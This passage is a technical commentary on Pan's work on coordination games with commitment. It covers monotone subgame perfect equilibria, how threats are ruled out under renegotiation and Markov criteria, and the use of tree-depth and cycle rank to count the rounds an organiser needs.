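Now add a small bonus εa₄ to player 1's payoff, with ε between 0 and 1. Committing in round 1 gives player 1 a payoff of 1 + ε, which is the highest possible and requires players 1 to 4 all to act. Player 5 then acts too. So everybody acts in every subgame perfect equilibrium, however small ε is. Under monotone strategies everybody acts with or without the bonus. (The strategies that Pan prints for the game without the bonus need a correction. After player 1 commits in round 1, they have player 4 act and player 5 stay out, although player 5 would do better by joining. The equilibrium works if player 5 acts whenever player 4 does.)

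The threat in Example 13 is fragile, but the one in Example 11 is not. In Example 11, players 1 and 2 each lose 1 by acting alone, and player 3 loses 1 by committing, so a small change in payoffs reverses none of these choices. Player 1 is indifferent between committing and waiting, but both lead to the same final actions, so the tie remains under any change in payoffs that depend only on final actions. The threat against the leader in the three-player example also survives small changes. An analyst who distrusts fragile equilibria can therefore discard the one in Example 13 without requiring monotone strategies, but the others remain.

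### Credible in what sense?

The obvious objection to the restriction is that it excludes credible threats, since subgame perfection already rules out empty ones and allows these. In Example 11, neither player 1 nor player 2 would want to back out alone when the time comes to carry out the threat.

Economists rely on threats of this kind elsewhere. In *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, Rasmusen (2017) describes Benoit and Krishna's 1985 result that when a game has several equilibria and the players repeat it often enough, the threat of moving to a worse equilibrium can enforce a wide range of behaviour. If we reject the threat in Example 11 because it harms the player who makes it, we must reject many of these too.

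Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, accept that conclusion. Their main case is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can keep cooperating by threatening to defect forever once anybody cheats. Carrying out the threat would make both players give up payoffs they could still have. Farrell and Maskin think the players would instead talk, overlook the incident and go back to cooperating. It is odd to suppose that players who believe cooperation is possible would abandon it because one of them once cheated. In their account, subgame perfection lets past play determine which equilibrium of the remaining game is played, even when that equilibrium is worse for everybody.

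The same reasoning applies more strongly to Example 11, because player 3 hasn't cheated anyone. Players 1 and 2 were about to coordinate, and after the commitment they face the same choice between the same two payoffs.

But this is an argument against threats that harm those who carry them out, and it does not directly concern whether a reply goes up or down. A modeller who finds it convincing could directly require players to avoid continuations that are worse for all of them, without assuming monotonicity.

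### Other ways to remove the threats

A natural version of that requirement is applied backwards from the last move. After every history, players choose an equilibrium of the remaining game such that no other available equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff. In Example 11, once player 3 has committed, the equilibrium in which nobody else acts gives the four players 0, 0, −1 and 0, and the one in which all act gives each of them 1. The players therefore choose the equilibrium in which all act, so player 3 commits and everybody acts. The Pareto requirement and monotonicity agree in this example.

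The Pareto requirement and monotonicity treat ordinary coordination failure differently. In the example with a leader and two followers, both followers do better when they act together, so the Pareto requirement makes them act whatever the leader does. This rules out the threat, but it also rules out the equilibrium in which the followers never act, which monotonicity allows.

Monotone strategies allow players to be stuck in a bad equilibrium, and exclude only the possibility that players become worse at coordinating because somebody else acted. This restriction is narrower than assuming that players always avoid worse equilibria, and the difference matters a great deal for the problems that motivate the literature. In crowdfunding, for example, everybody does best in the highest equilibrium of the stage game, so backers who always avoided worse equilibria would choose it in a single round,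 and the organiser would have nothing to design. The narrower restriction suits a modeller who takes coordination failure seriously.

Farrell and Maskin's own criterion lies between the two. They call a subgame perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the continuations it prescribes after different histories is strictly better for every player than another. Always repeating a bad one-shot equilibrium passes this test because it has only one continuation. Their strong version also compares the equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones, so it rejects many bad equilibria, but in some games no equilibrium satisfies it. They report that a standard model of price competition has no such equilibrium when the players are patient.

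Farrell and Maskin show that cooperation can often survive the weak test if the punishment does not hurt the player who was cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the offender can be made to cooperate for a while as the other player defects. Threats that hurt only their target therefore remain available. The monotonicity restriction, by contrast, does not depend on whom a threat hurts. In the earlier free-riding game, where player 2 acts only if player 1 has not, monotonicity removes the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even though that equilibrium passes both the Pareto requirement and a renegotiation test.

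The weak test is designed for repeated games, in which the players face the same game after every history. The two followers also face the same game after either of the leader's choices, so the test is easy to apply to them by comparing their own payoffs after each choice. It fits a commitment game less well, because each commitment changes which outcomes are still possible.

Another way to judge the threats is to use *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which players may condition only on those parts of the past that still matter for the choices and payoffs ahead. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, make this precise by grouping histories together whenever a player ranks the remaining strategies the same way after each of them, given that the other players also respect the grouping. They want to exclude behaviour in which each player pays attention to some event only because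 the others do, as in the followers' threat. The leader's action doesn't affect the followers' payoffs, so followers using Markov strategies must reply to both actions in the same way.

Here are the four plans open to the followers under each criterion:

| The followers' plan | Monotone | Pareto | Weakly renegotiation-proof | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | kept | removed | kept | kept |
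| Act only if the leader acts | kept | removed | removed | removed |
| Always act | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Act only if the leader does not | removed | removed | removed | removed |

All four criteria remove the threat. Only monotonicity also allows the leader's action to encourage the followers. Such encouragement seems plausible, and it is why a campaign organiser might want well-known backers to go first.

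The Markov criterion is less useful than the table suggests. If the leader's action adds even a tiny amount e to each follower's return from acting, the two histories count as different states, and the followers may again respond to them differently. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge this discontinuity and propose the principle that minor causes should have minor effects. Under this principle, the analyst looks for equilibria of the slightly changed game that are close to the Markov equilibria of the original, and they prove that such equilibria generally exist. The threat then stays excluded when e is small, but the principle doesn't specify how small e must be.

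The criterion rules out even less in commitment games. Maskin and Tirole treat two histories as different states whenever any player's available actions differ between them. A player who has committed can no longer choose 0, so every new commitment creates a new state, even for players whose payoffs it doesn't affect. Players 1 and 2 in Example 11 may therefore react to player 3's commitment, and their threat counts as Markov. The criterion forbids players only from reacting to when somebody committed, if the same players are committed either way.

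Pan's other reason for not using Markov perfection is that the theory needs conditions that commitment games don't satisfy. The difficulty is that players may sort histories differently. In Maskin and Tirole's example, player 1 chooses A, B or C, after which player 2 faces the same problem following A or B, and player 3 faces the same problem following B or C, so no single list of states works for both players. Maskin and Tirole avoid this by assuming that any two players who move together can affect each other's decisions. Example 11 violates that assumption, because player 3 can't affect player 1's decisions. But they also prove that without it there is still a unique coarsest way to sort histories, with a separate list for each player, so Markov perfection can still be applied to Pan's games. The better reason for not using it is that it doesn't rule out the threats.

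### The designer who plans for the worst

Another objection is that the restriction conflicts with the purpose of the analysis. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't trust the players to act in the designer's favour and judges every policy by its worst case. Pan's organiser takes the same approach. But an organiser who assumes monotone strategies excludes some of the bad cases before looking for the worst one, so the resulting guarantee holds only if the assumption does.

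In Example 11 with two rounds, the organiser who assumes monotone strategies can promise that all four players will act. Without the assumption, the organiser can promise this only for players 1 and 2.

One reply is that every worst-case analysis leaves something out. Pan's analysis also excludes randomised strategies, and assuming equilibrium play excludes much more. The restriction is a problem only if the organiser has reason to fear the cases it excludes. A campaign organiser may worry that backers will wait for each other, but not that a new pledge will drive existing supporters away.

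That reply is reasonable for a campaign, but a bank regulator might not want to depend on it. The alternative is to work out what else would be needed without the assumption. In Example 11, one more round is enough. Suppose there are three rounds and player 3 commits in the first. Player 1 can now secure 1 by committing in round 2, after which player 2 will act. Player 1 can get at most 1, and only if both of them act, so both end up acting. Player 4 then acts too, and player 3 earns 1, which is also the most player 3 can get. Player 3 can therefore always bring everybody in by committing first, so everybody acts in every subgame perfect equilibrium. The threat worked with two rounds only because players 1 and 2 had no opportunity to recover after player 3's commitment.

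Similarly, in the example with the leader, the two followers always act if they move one after the other, so the leader has nothing to fear.

Pan assumes that the organiser prefers fewer periods, because investors who can withdraw only on fixed dates want compensation. But the organiser can at least compare the expense of adding periods with the risk of relying on the assumption that strategies are monotone. A paper that uses monotone equilibrium for a worst-case guarantee would be more useful if it also reported the guarantee without that restriction, where it can be computed.

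### Questions for an actual game

One test of an excluded threat is whether the player who gives the low reply would still lower their action if everyone else still to move carried on as they would have after the lower history. In Example 11, player 1 would not, since player 1 does best by acting as long as player 2 does. The low reply is then a coordination failure, which monotonicity might reasonably rule out. A player who would lower their action anyway, as in the free-riding game or a park that already has enough donors, is following their own interest, so a model that forbids this reply describes a different game.

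If the low reply is a failure of coordination, it matters whether anybody benefits from the fear of it, and in Example 11 nobody does. Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 each lose 0.5 when player 3 acts, perhaps because they are firms sharing a technical standard that player 3, a rival, wants to adopt. They would each earn 1 if player 3 stayed out and 0.5 if everybody acted. Once player 3 had committed, stopping would still lower their payoffs by 1 each, but they now have a reason to want others to believe they would stop. If they expect to meet further rivals, they may even have a reason to stop once. Common interests fails in this version, so the payoff check should already have raised the question.

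It also matters whether the players can talk between the high action and their reply. Players 1 and 2 don't need anyone else's agreement to keep acting, and neither has a reason to mislead the other, since a player who plans to stay out gets 0 whatever the other does. A short conversation would probably be enough for them, but thousands of depositors who don't know each other can't have one.

In groups of intermediate size, the answer depends on who has to agree. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their criteria suit games with more than two players, because some players could make a deal among themselves. In Example 13, after player 4 commits, player 5 earns 1 whether or not players 1, 2 and 3 stop acting. A deal to keep acting therefore doesn't benefit everybody, but it does benefit the three players who have to make it, which is presumably enough.

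Talking again may also fail to restore cooperation if a player could exploit that cooperation in later rounds. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Asheim in which two players have agreed to punish an offender but could both gain by forgiving instead. Neither trusts the offer to forgive, because the other could cheat during the reconciliation and then insist on returning to the original agreement. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls a satisfactory treatment of renegotiation a longstanding challenge. This obstacle disappears in the last round of a commitment game because no later rounds remain.

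It also matters what observers would infer from the high action. In an example from Rasmusen, the inference benefits both players. Two players repeat a coordination game for 20 rounds. In each round, each earns x if both choose x, and −500 if their choices differ. There is a tiny chance that a player is of a type that can only choose one particular number between 0 and 100. If both choose 5 in every round, each earns 100 in total. A player who instead chooses 100 in the first round seems to be a type that always chooses 100, so the other follows, and each earns −500 + 19 × 100 = 1,400. Coordination on a low number therefore unravels, and on these figures only numbers of at least 70 are safe from such a move (Rasmusen prints 92.5). With four players, one early mover may not draw in the rest, and the argument works only if the unusual types are more than vanishingly rare.

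A high action can also signal bad news. When a bank's owners suddenly invest more of their own money, depositors may take it as a sign of confidence or as a sign that the bank is in trouble. A large early pledge to a crowdfunding campaign might come from an enthusiast or from the creator's family. If an informed player is more likely to take the high action when things are going wrong, a sensible observer may respond by leaving, even though the payoffs satisfy every complementarity condition the theorems require.

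## Finding the monotone equilibria

A strategy covers every history, so listing strategies to see which of them form a monotone equilibrium is impractical beyond a handful of players. Pan gives procedures that work with sets of players instead. They show which sets can end up acting and how many rounds it takes before everybody is certain to act. All of these results come from one preprint. It contains several slips, but its main arguments work for games with two actions that satisfy Pan's payoff conditions. (Players with a dominant action take it in every equilibrium, so the analyst can fix their actions first and study the rest.)

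Equilibria are easiest to compute in threshold games. Each player has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that player wants to act. A player who acts gets 1 if at least that many others act and −1 if fewer do, and a player who stays out gets 0. In a group of three with thresholds 2, 2, 2, each player needs both of the others to act. A group of four might have thresholds 1, 2, 3, 3, and a group of five might have 1, 1, 4, 4, 4. In all three groups, the stage game has an equilibrium in which nobody acts and another in which everybody does. The group of five has a third, in which only players 1 and 2 act.

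### Outcomes without commitments

The rest builds on Pan's Lemma 2. By this lemma, for every monotone equilibrium of a commitment game, there is another with the same outcome in which nobody commits before the last round.

The construction starts from the original equilibrium but has everybody wait until the last round. The players then take the commitments actually made, add those the original equilibrium called for in earlier rounds, and act as the original strategies prescribe after this combined record. Suppose that in the group of five, player 1 was going to commit in round 1 and player 2 was going to join in round 2. Now both wait and commit in round 2. If player 5 unexpectedly commits in round 1, everybody responds as though players 1 and 5 had both committed.

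Three kinds of player might want to depart from the new plan:

1. One who commits when the original equilibrium said to wait. This has the same consequences as it had originally, when it didn't pay.
2. One who commits when the original equilibrium said to commit. The others already count that commitment, so nothing changes.
3. One who should have committed earlier and now, in the last round, is free to choose 0. In the original equilibrium this player chose to commit, although waiting would have paid at least as much as staying out when nobody acts, by common interests. So acting pays at least that much too, and deviation-proofness implies that the player wants to act, given what the others do.

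Monotonicity matters in the third case, where somebody else commits unexpectedly after the player's scheduled commitment. If strategies are monotone, this can only raise the others' actions, so by single-crossing the player still wants to act. Without monotonicity, the others might drop out.

Pan states the lemma for all subgame perfect equilibria, but the construction fails for some of them. Let players 2 and 3 match each other, let player 1 want to act only if both of them do, and let player 4 want to act only if player 2 does. There are three rounds. Player 1 commits in round 1. In the last round, players 2 and 3 stay out if player 1 committed in round 1 and player 4 committed in round 2, and everybody acts after all other histories. This is subgame perfect. If we remove player 1's commitment and let player 4 commit in round 2, the construction has player 1 act in the last round while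 players 2 and 3 stay out, which lowers player 1's payoff by 1.

Deviation-proofness also matters. In the earlier two-player game, player 1 pledges a dominated action because player 2 will copy it. Without the pledge, player 1 would choose 0 in the last round.

The lemma also relies on payoffs that depend only on final actions. Pan allows payoffs to depend somewhat on timing, under two conditions. Timing must never reverse a player's ranking of two final outcomes, and committing from the start must never be a player's best reply to a fixed course of play by the others. An early-bird discount for backers would violate the second condition.

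### More rounds, fewer outcomes

Pan's Proposition 1 follows almost at once. Every monotone outcome of the game with T + 1 rounds is also a monotone outcome of the game with T rounds. If nobody commits early in an equilibrium of the longer game, the players face exactly the T-round game after the first round, and they play a monotone equilibrium of it that leads to the same outcome. The one-round game is just the stage game, so every monotone outcome is a stage-game equilibrium.

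The outcomes can only become fewer, and Corollary 1 says where this ends. With as many rounds as players, the only outcome is that everybody acts. The proof adds one player at a time. Suppose the claim holds for n − 1 players and that, in a game with n players and n rounds, some player stays out. That player could commit in round 1, leaving n − 1 others with n − 1 rounds, all of whom would then act. By the strict part of common interests, the player prefers this to staying out. (This particular result does not need monotone strategies, and earlier work on commitment reached similar conclusions without them.)

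For fewer rounds, Pan's Proposition 2 gives a test of whether a set X of players can be the outcome:

- X must be an equilibrium of the stage game.
- Fix the members of X at action 1 and consider the game among everyone else, with the same number of rounds. That game must have a monotone equilibrium in which nobody acts.

The second part relies on monotone strategies, which let the outsiders take the actions of X as given. In Example 11, players 1 and 2 match each other, and players 3 and 4 each need one of those two as well as each other. With two rounds, the set of players 1 and 2 does not satisfy this part, because players 3 and 4 would then act.

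In the group of five, the set of players 1 and 2 passes the test with two rounds. Even counting on those two, each of players 3, 4 and 5 still needs the other two to join. If one of the three committed, the remaining two would choose simultaneously and might both stay out. A third round removes this problem.

| Rounds | Possible outcomes | Certain to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody; players 1 and 2; everybody | nobody |
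| 2 | players 1 and 2; everybody | players 1 and 2 |
| 3 or more | everybody | everybody |

The last column makes sense because a least outcome always exists. Pan's Lemma 3 shows that if each player stays out in some monotone outcome, then there is a monotone outcome in which they all stay out. More generally, for any two monotone outcomes, the largest stage-game equilibrium below both is also a monotone outcome. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) shows how to find that equilibrium when each player has only two actions and is never indifferent. The procedure starts with the players who act in both outcomes and removes anyone who no longer wants to act, until nobody wants to leave.

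### Dominate, delete, divide

Testing every set is slow, and an organiser usually wants to know only how many rounds it takes before everybody is certain to act. Pan's Theorem 1 computes this number by repeatedly making the game smaller, with three operations:

- Dominate: if a player wants to act even when nobody else still in the game does, fix that player at 1. This adds no rounds.
- Delete: choose a player, let that player commit, and solve the game among the others with the player fixed at 1. This adds one round.
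- Divide: choose a group whose members all strictly want to act when the group acts and nobody else does. Solve the group's own game with the outsiders fixed at 0, and the outsiders' game with the group fixed at 1. The answer is the larger of the two numbers.

A game with no players left counts as 1, for the final round. If a player can be dominated, the procedure does that first. Otherwise, it tries every deletion and division and keeps the smallest total.

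With thresholds 2, 2, 2, nobody wants to act alone and no smaller group is content by itself, so the only option is deletion. Once player 3 has committed, players 1 and 2 each still need the other, so a second player has to commit. The last player then wants to act. The two deletions and the final round make three rounds, the maximum Corollary 1 requires for three players.

Four players with thresholds 1, 2, 3, 3 need only two rounds, even though two of them have higher thresholds than anyone in the group of three. If player 4 commits, player 1 has the one partner needed and wants to act. Player 2 then has two partners, and player 3 has three. Player 4 can foresee this, so player 4 commits and earns 1 instead of the 0 from nobody acting. One round would not be enough, because nobody acting would then be an equilibrium.

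Players join within the last round, each reasoning through the process without seeing it happen. The order in which the analyst considers them doesn't matter, because a player who wants to act still wants to when more of the others do. Neary shows that when players in such games switch one at a time, and only from low to high, they always reach the same outcome.

Why deletion works depends on what the deleted player would otherwise do. Suppose the game has T rounds and the others need T − 1 rounds after player i commits. If i stayed out in a monotone equilibrium, i would do better to commit in round 1 and bring everybody in. If i acts at the end anyway, monotonicity implies that i acts after every history, so the others can count on it from the start and have T rounds, one more than they need.

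The second argument fails without monotone strategies. In Example 13, player 1 acts anyway, so they have no reason to commit early to get everyone to join.

Division depends on monotonicity even more directly, because it requires that nothing the outsiders do can disrupt the group. In Example 11, the analyst can divide the players into two pairs. Players 1 and 2 need two rounds alone, and players 3 and 4 need two rounds once they can count on players 1 and 2, so the total is two. With only the other two operations, the total would be three, which is also how many rounds it takes for subgame perfection to guarantee that everybody acts.

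An organiser may care about only some of the players. The number of rounds for a set X is the smallest total for any group that contains X and whose members strictly prefer to act when only the group acts. In the group of five, players 1 and 2 form such a group by themselves and need two rounds.

### Counting thresholds

When each player cares only about how many others act, Pan's algorithm replaces the search with a single pass. It orders the players by threshold and keeps a count of those already in. At each step, the remaining player with the lowest threshold joins if that threshold is no higher than the count. Otherwise, the remaining player with the highest threshold commits. The algorithm stops when one player is left, who will want to act because everybody else does. The number of rounds is the number of commitments plus one.

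| Step | Thresholds 2, 2, 2 | Thresholds 1, 2, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 3 commits, 1 in | player 4 commits, 1 in |
| 2 | player 2 commits, 2 in | player 1 joins, 2 in |
| 3 | only player 1 left | player 2 joins, 3 in |
| 4 | | only player 3 left |
| Rounds needed | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The player who is hardest to persuade should commit, since an easily persuaded player will join anyway. If player 1 committed first in the group of four, only one player would be in, which is not enough for any of the others to join. Somebody else would also have to commit, and the total would be three.

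If every player has the same threshold k, they need k + 1 rounds, however many players there are. For example, backers who each want to see two others need three rounds, whether there are three of them or a thousand. When thresholds can differ, the highest ones for which k + 1 rounds are enough are k, k + 1, k + 2 and so on up to n − 1, with all remaining players also at n − 1. For four players and two rounds, these are 1, 2, 3, 3.

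A version of this shortcut works for any game in which the analyst can order the players so that those who are harder to persuade also have more influence on the others. The last player in the order is then always the right one to delete. If the most influential players are also the easiest to persuade, the analyst has to use the full recursion.

### Players who need particular others

In a weakest-link game, each player wants to act only if certain other players all do. For example, a supplier might invest only if its two main customers do. The analyst can draw such a game as a network, with an arrow from player j to player i if i needs j. A group is strongly connected if the arrows lead from any member to any other, which means that all its members depend on one another, directly or indirectly.

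Pan's Proposition 5 shows that the number of rounds needed is the network's tree-depth, computed as follows:

- A single player has depth 1.
- If the network is not strongly connected, split it into its largest strongly connected parts. Its depth is that of the deepest part.
- If a network of two or more players is strongly connected, remove the player whose removal leaves the smallest depth, and add 1.

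The splitting corresponds to dividing the game and the removal to deleting a player.

Pan's paper gives two conflicting definitions of tree-depth. One sets the depth of a single player at 1, as here. The other sets the depth of an empty network at 1 and counts a single player as strongly connected, so a single player has depth 2 and a matching pair has depth 3. A matching pair needs two rounds, so only the first definition gives the right answer.

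| Network | Rounds needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Star: the centre needs every other player, and they need only the centre | 2 | after the centre commits, nobody needs anyone else |
| Directed ring: each player needs the one before | 2 | one commitment breaks the ring, and the rest follow in turn |
| Two-way line of 7: each player needs both neighbours | 3 | the middle player commits, which leaves two separate lines of 3 |
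| Complete network of n players | n | each commitment leaves a complete network with one player fewer |

The two-way line is the simplest case of my-neighbour-first coordination, and the number of rounds it needs grows very slowly with its length. With d rounds, the line can have up to 2ᵈ − 1 players, so ten rounds are enough for a thousand players, while a complete network of that size would need a thousand rounds.

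For a smaller set of players, the analyst keeps only the part of the network they depend on, directly or through others. A player who depends on a group that is slow to coordinate has to wait for it.

The directed version of tree-depth is an old measure, cycle rank, with a different starting value. Pan presented it as an extension, believing that tree-depth had been defined only for two-way networks. Gruber (2011), in *Digraph Complexity Measures and Applications in Formal Language Theory*, traces cycle rank to Eggan and Büchi's work in the 1960s on regular expressions, which are formulas for describing sets of strings. A network without loops has cycle rank 0, so the number of rounds is the cycle rank plus one. For two-way networks, *On Balanced Separators, Treewidth, and Cycle Rank* (2010) lists several other names for the same measure and notes that some authors' versions differ by one,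 so anyone using published results or software should check the starting value.

Weakest-link games also help analyze other games. A support network (Pan calls it a "sufficient" graph) assigns each player a set of others whose acting is enough to make that player strictly want to act, with an arrow from each of them to the player. Pan shows that the number of rounds a game needs is the smallest tree-depth among its support networks. With thresholds 1, 2, 3, 3, player 1 can rely on any one of the other three, player 2 on any two, and players 3 and 4 must rely on everyone else, which gives nine networks with no unnecessary arrows. If player 1 relies on player 4, and player 2 on players 1 and 4, removing player 4 leaves no loops, and the depth is 2. If players 1 and 2 rely on each other instead, a loop remains after player 4 is removed, and the depth is 3.

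### Choosing who moves first

In an order-of-moves game, the organiser chooses who moves when. For any given order, the analyst can find the smallest monotone equilibrium by working backwards from the last period. After each history, the analyst starts with none of that period's players acting and adds those who want to act until nobody else wants to. The analyst then does the same for each earlier period, with each player taking the later replies into account. Every reply found this way is monotone, since a higher history only gives players more reason to act.

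Pan's Theorem 2 connects this procedure to support networks. An order guarantees that everybody acts in every monotone equilibrium exactly when the game has a support network in which every loop has a single earliest mover. (If the organiser wants to guarantee only some players' actions, the network can leave out others, but the players in it may then rely only on one another.)

For thresholds 1, 2, 3, 3, the order "player 4, then the other three together" passes this test with the network described above, because every loop runs through player 4. The order "player 1, then the other three together" fails with any network, because players 3 and 4 both need everybody, including each other, and they move at the same time. The others may all stay out after player 1 acts, so player 1 stays out too.

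The proof uses monotonicity to compare an early mover's two choices. If the player acts, the others in the support network follow, so acting is strictly best against those replies. The others may reply differently if the player stays out, so the proof also needs common interests to conclude that acting is better. Common interests applies only if the others' actions are at least as high after the player acts as after the player stays out. This condition fails when followers punish a leader for acting.

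It also lets the organiser combine two orders. If one order guarantees that a set M₁ acts, and another with the same number of periods guarantees that a set M₂ acts, the organiser can keep everyone in M₁ in their period from the first order and put the rest of M₂ in their periods from the second. The new order guarantees that both sets act, because nothing the added players do can make members of M₁ drop out (Pan's Proposition 4). So there is a best order for each number of periods. There may not be one under subgame perfection, as Example 10 showed.

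Pan's main result (Theorem 3) is that, with T periods, the best order of moves has the same least outcome as the commitment game with T rounds. Both problems reduce to finding support networks with a tree-depth of at most T. In the commitment game, tree-depth counts the deletions. When choosing an order of moves, players should move in the order they are removed. Players in separate parts of the network can be removed at the same stage, so they can move in the same period. In Example 11, players 1 and 3 can move first and players 2 and 4 second.

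Kim, Kwon and Lee (2026) independently prove the network part of this in *An FPT algorithm for cycle rank on semi-complete digraphs*, which is not about games. They show that the cycle rank is the smallest k for which we can rank the points of a network from 0 to k so that every closed walk has a unique highest-ranked point. If higher-ranked points move earlier, this is Pan's condition on loops, with k + 1 periods.

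Both arrangements guarantee the same outcome. To set an order of moves, the organiser must know whom to put first, and a mistake can lose the guarantee. In a commitment game, the organiser only needs to know the number of rounds, because any player who could usefully go first is free to do so. However, every player must be present in every round.

Only a few game lengths are worth considering. If going from t − 1 to t periods adds anyone to the guaranteed set, it adds at least t players. This is because the newcomers need t periods even when they can count on everyone already in the set, and by Corollary 1 a group never needs more periods than it has members. With 100 players, at most 12 increases in length can add players, because 2 + 3 + … + 13 = 90 and adding 14 would exceed 100. Including the stage game, that leaves at most 13 lengths to consider.

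### When players become keener to act

Pan shows in Proposition 3 that, for a fixed number of rounds, the least monotone outcome rises or stays the same when a parameter, such as a subsidy to everyone who acts, strengthens the players' incentives to act. This is easy to see from the three operations. A player who wants to act alone still wants to when the incentive is stronger, and a group that is content by itself remains content. Every sequence of operations that was available before is still available, so the number of rounds can't increase.

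Lowering one player's threshold can be enough to remove a round. If one of the three players with threshold 2 becomes willing to act with only one other, the thresholds become 1, 2, 2. Player 3 commits, player 1 joins, and player 2 then has two others, so the group needs two rounds instead of three.

But paying one player to act regardless of what the others do reduces the number of rounds the whole group needs by at most one, because the player could instead commit without payment in one extra round. The effect on part of the group can be much larger. In an example of Pan's, players 1 to 4 all need one another, and players 5 to 9 form a star with player 1 at the centre. Players 5 to 9 need four rounds, because they have to wait until player 1 can count on players 2, 3 and 4. If the organiser pays player 1 to act, players 5 to 9 need only one round, while the number for the whole group falls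 from four to three.

### How hard the computation is

Finding the number of rounds is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. This is true even for weakest-link games, where the problem is to find the network's tree-depth. Pan cites a hardness result for two-way networks, and Gruber proves that the problem is also hard in directed networks where at most two arrows leave each point. Reversing all the arrows doesn't change the tree-depth, so the problem is just as hard when no player needs more than two others.

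This matters less to an organiser who can run only a few rounds. Kim and colleagues cite an algorithm that checks whether the cycle rank of a network with n points is at most w in a time that grows like nʷ. To check whether three rounds are enough, the organiser checks whether the cycle rank is at most 2, which takes a time that grows with the square of the number of players. It is an open question whether there is an algorithm that works for all networks and whose running time has a power of n that doesn't rise with w. Gruber also gives a fast approximate method, whose error grows only slowly with the size of the network.

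For games that aren't drawn as networks, the full recursion is practical only for small groups. In each smaller game it produces, every player is either still choosing, fixed at 1, or fixed at 0. With n players, there are therefore at most 3ⁿ of these games, which is 59,049 for ten players and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

### Three actions

Theorem 3 does not extend to games with more than two actions. In Pan's Example 15, players 1 and 2 can each choose 0, 1 or 2, and the other four players choose 0 or 1:

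- Player 1 gains 1 by choosing at least 1 if player 2 does so too, and loses 1 otherwise.
- Going up to 2 gives player 1 another 1 if player 2 chooses at least 1 and players 3 and 4 both act, and costs 1 otherwise.
- Players 3 and 4 each want to act only if player 1 chooses 2.
- Player 2 has the same incentives with players 5 and 6 in place of players 3 and 4, and those two want to act only if player 2 chooses 2.

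In a commitment game with two rounds, player 1 can commit to 2 in round 1. Players 3 and 4 then want to act, and player 2 wants to choose at least 1, so player 1 gets a payoff of 2, the highest possible. Player 2 can secure a payoff of 2 in the same way. Both can get 2 only if everybody takes their highest action, so that is the only equilibrium outcome.

No order of moves with two periods guarantees it. If player 1 moves first and everyone else second, player 1 chooses 2 and brings in players 3 and 4. But player 2 may stop at 1 because players 5 and 6 stay out, and they may stay out because player 2 stops at 1. (Pan's text has players 2, 3 and 4 choosing 0 here, which must be a misprint, since each of them would lose by it.) If player 2 moves first, the same problem arises with players 1, 3 and 4. If players 1 and 2 move together, each may choose 0 because the other does. Moving some of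 the other four to the first period doesn't help, because they would have to act before knowing that players 1 and 2 will.

Three periods are enough, with player 1 moving first, player 2 second and the other four last. In the commitment game, players 1 and 2 can both move first, while a sequential game has to put one before the other. With two actions this makes no difference, because a player who joins in response to someone else's move is already taking the highest action. With three, player 2 can take the middle action and still have to move before players 5 and 6 to get them to join. A modeller whose players choose how much to contribute, rather than just whether to contribute, therefore has to solve the commitment game and the sequential game separately.

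## When subgame perfection alone gives the same answer

In some games, subgame perfection leads to the same outcomes whether or not strategies are restricted to be monotone. A modeller who can show this may use the procedures of the previous section without defending the monotonicity assumption. Whether it holds depends largely on how many players move at once.

### One mover at a time

Let players 1, 2 and 3 move in that order, each choosing 0 or 1 after seeing the earlier choices. If their payoffs satisfy Pan's three conditions (single-crossing, common interests and deviation-proofness), every subgame perfect equilibrium is monotone.

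An earlier section showed that, because player 3 moves last and alone, the conditions imply that player 3's action never falls as the history rises, however player 3 breaks ties. We write r(a₁,a₂) for this action.

Player 2 observes a₁ and anticipates player 3's response r. Let u₂(x; y, z) be player 2's payoff when player 2 chooses x, player 1 chooses y and player 3 chooses z. Suppose player 2 acts when player 1 stays out, so that u₂(1; 0, r(0,1)) ≥ u₂(0; 0, r(0,0)). For player 2's strategy to be monotone, player 2 must also act when player 1 acts.

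1. Since r(0,1) is at least as high as r(0,0), deviation-proofness gives u₂(1; 0, r(0,1)) ≥ u₂(0; 0, r(0,1)).
2. Now let player 1's action rise to 1. Since r(1,1) is at least as high as r(0,1), single-crossing gives u₂(1; 1, r(1,1)) ≥ u₂(0; 1, r(1,1)). Acting is therefore player 2's best reply to (1, r(1,1)).
3. Since r(1,1) is at least as high as r(1,0), common interests makes this payoff at least as large as the best one available against (1, r(1,0)), and so at least u₂(0; 1, r(1,0)).

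The strict parts of the conditions make the last comparison strict, so player 2 is not indifferent. Player 1 has seen nothing before moving, so any choice is monotone. The restriction to monotone strategies therefore removes no equilibrium. The same steps work for a longer sequence of players who move one at a time, if r stands for the combined replies of everyone who moves later.

A similar chain of inequalities in an earlier section relied on the assumption that the followers' strategies were monotone. Here we can prove that they are. The last mover's strategy is monotone by single-crossing, and the monotonicity of the other followers' strategies then follows one by one, working backward.

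Suppose each of the three players wants to act only if both of the others do. Player 3 acts only after seeing both of the others act, so player 2 acts only if player 1 did, and player 1 acts because the others will follow. Subgame perfection therefore implies that replies are increasing in earlier actions, without a separate assumption.

Ties can cause problems only when the payoffs violate the strict parts of the conditions, as the fixed-salary official's payoffs did.

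### Several players replying together

Threats become possible when players who move together have more than one equilibrium after some history. In an order-of-moves game, the modeller can start by identifying these histories. If there are no such histories and no ties, the game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium. Under Pan's conditions, that equilibrium must be monotone, because a monotone equilibrium always exists.

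If the later players have several equilibria, the modeller can compare each earlier mover's lowest equilibrium payoff from acting with the mover's highest equilibrium payoff from staying out. If the first is larger, no threat can keep the mover out. In the three-player example with a leader and two followers, the first is 1 and the second is 2, so a threat could keep the leader out.

### Pan's four classes

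Pan's Proposition 11 lists classes of games in which the restriction doesn't change the outcomes, or at least doesn't change the lowest one. Two of the classes need a stronger version of common interests, which requires a player to be better off in any situation where acting is best for them than in any situation where staying out is best. The original condition requires this only when the two situations can be ranked.

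| Game | Stronger condition needed? | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
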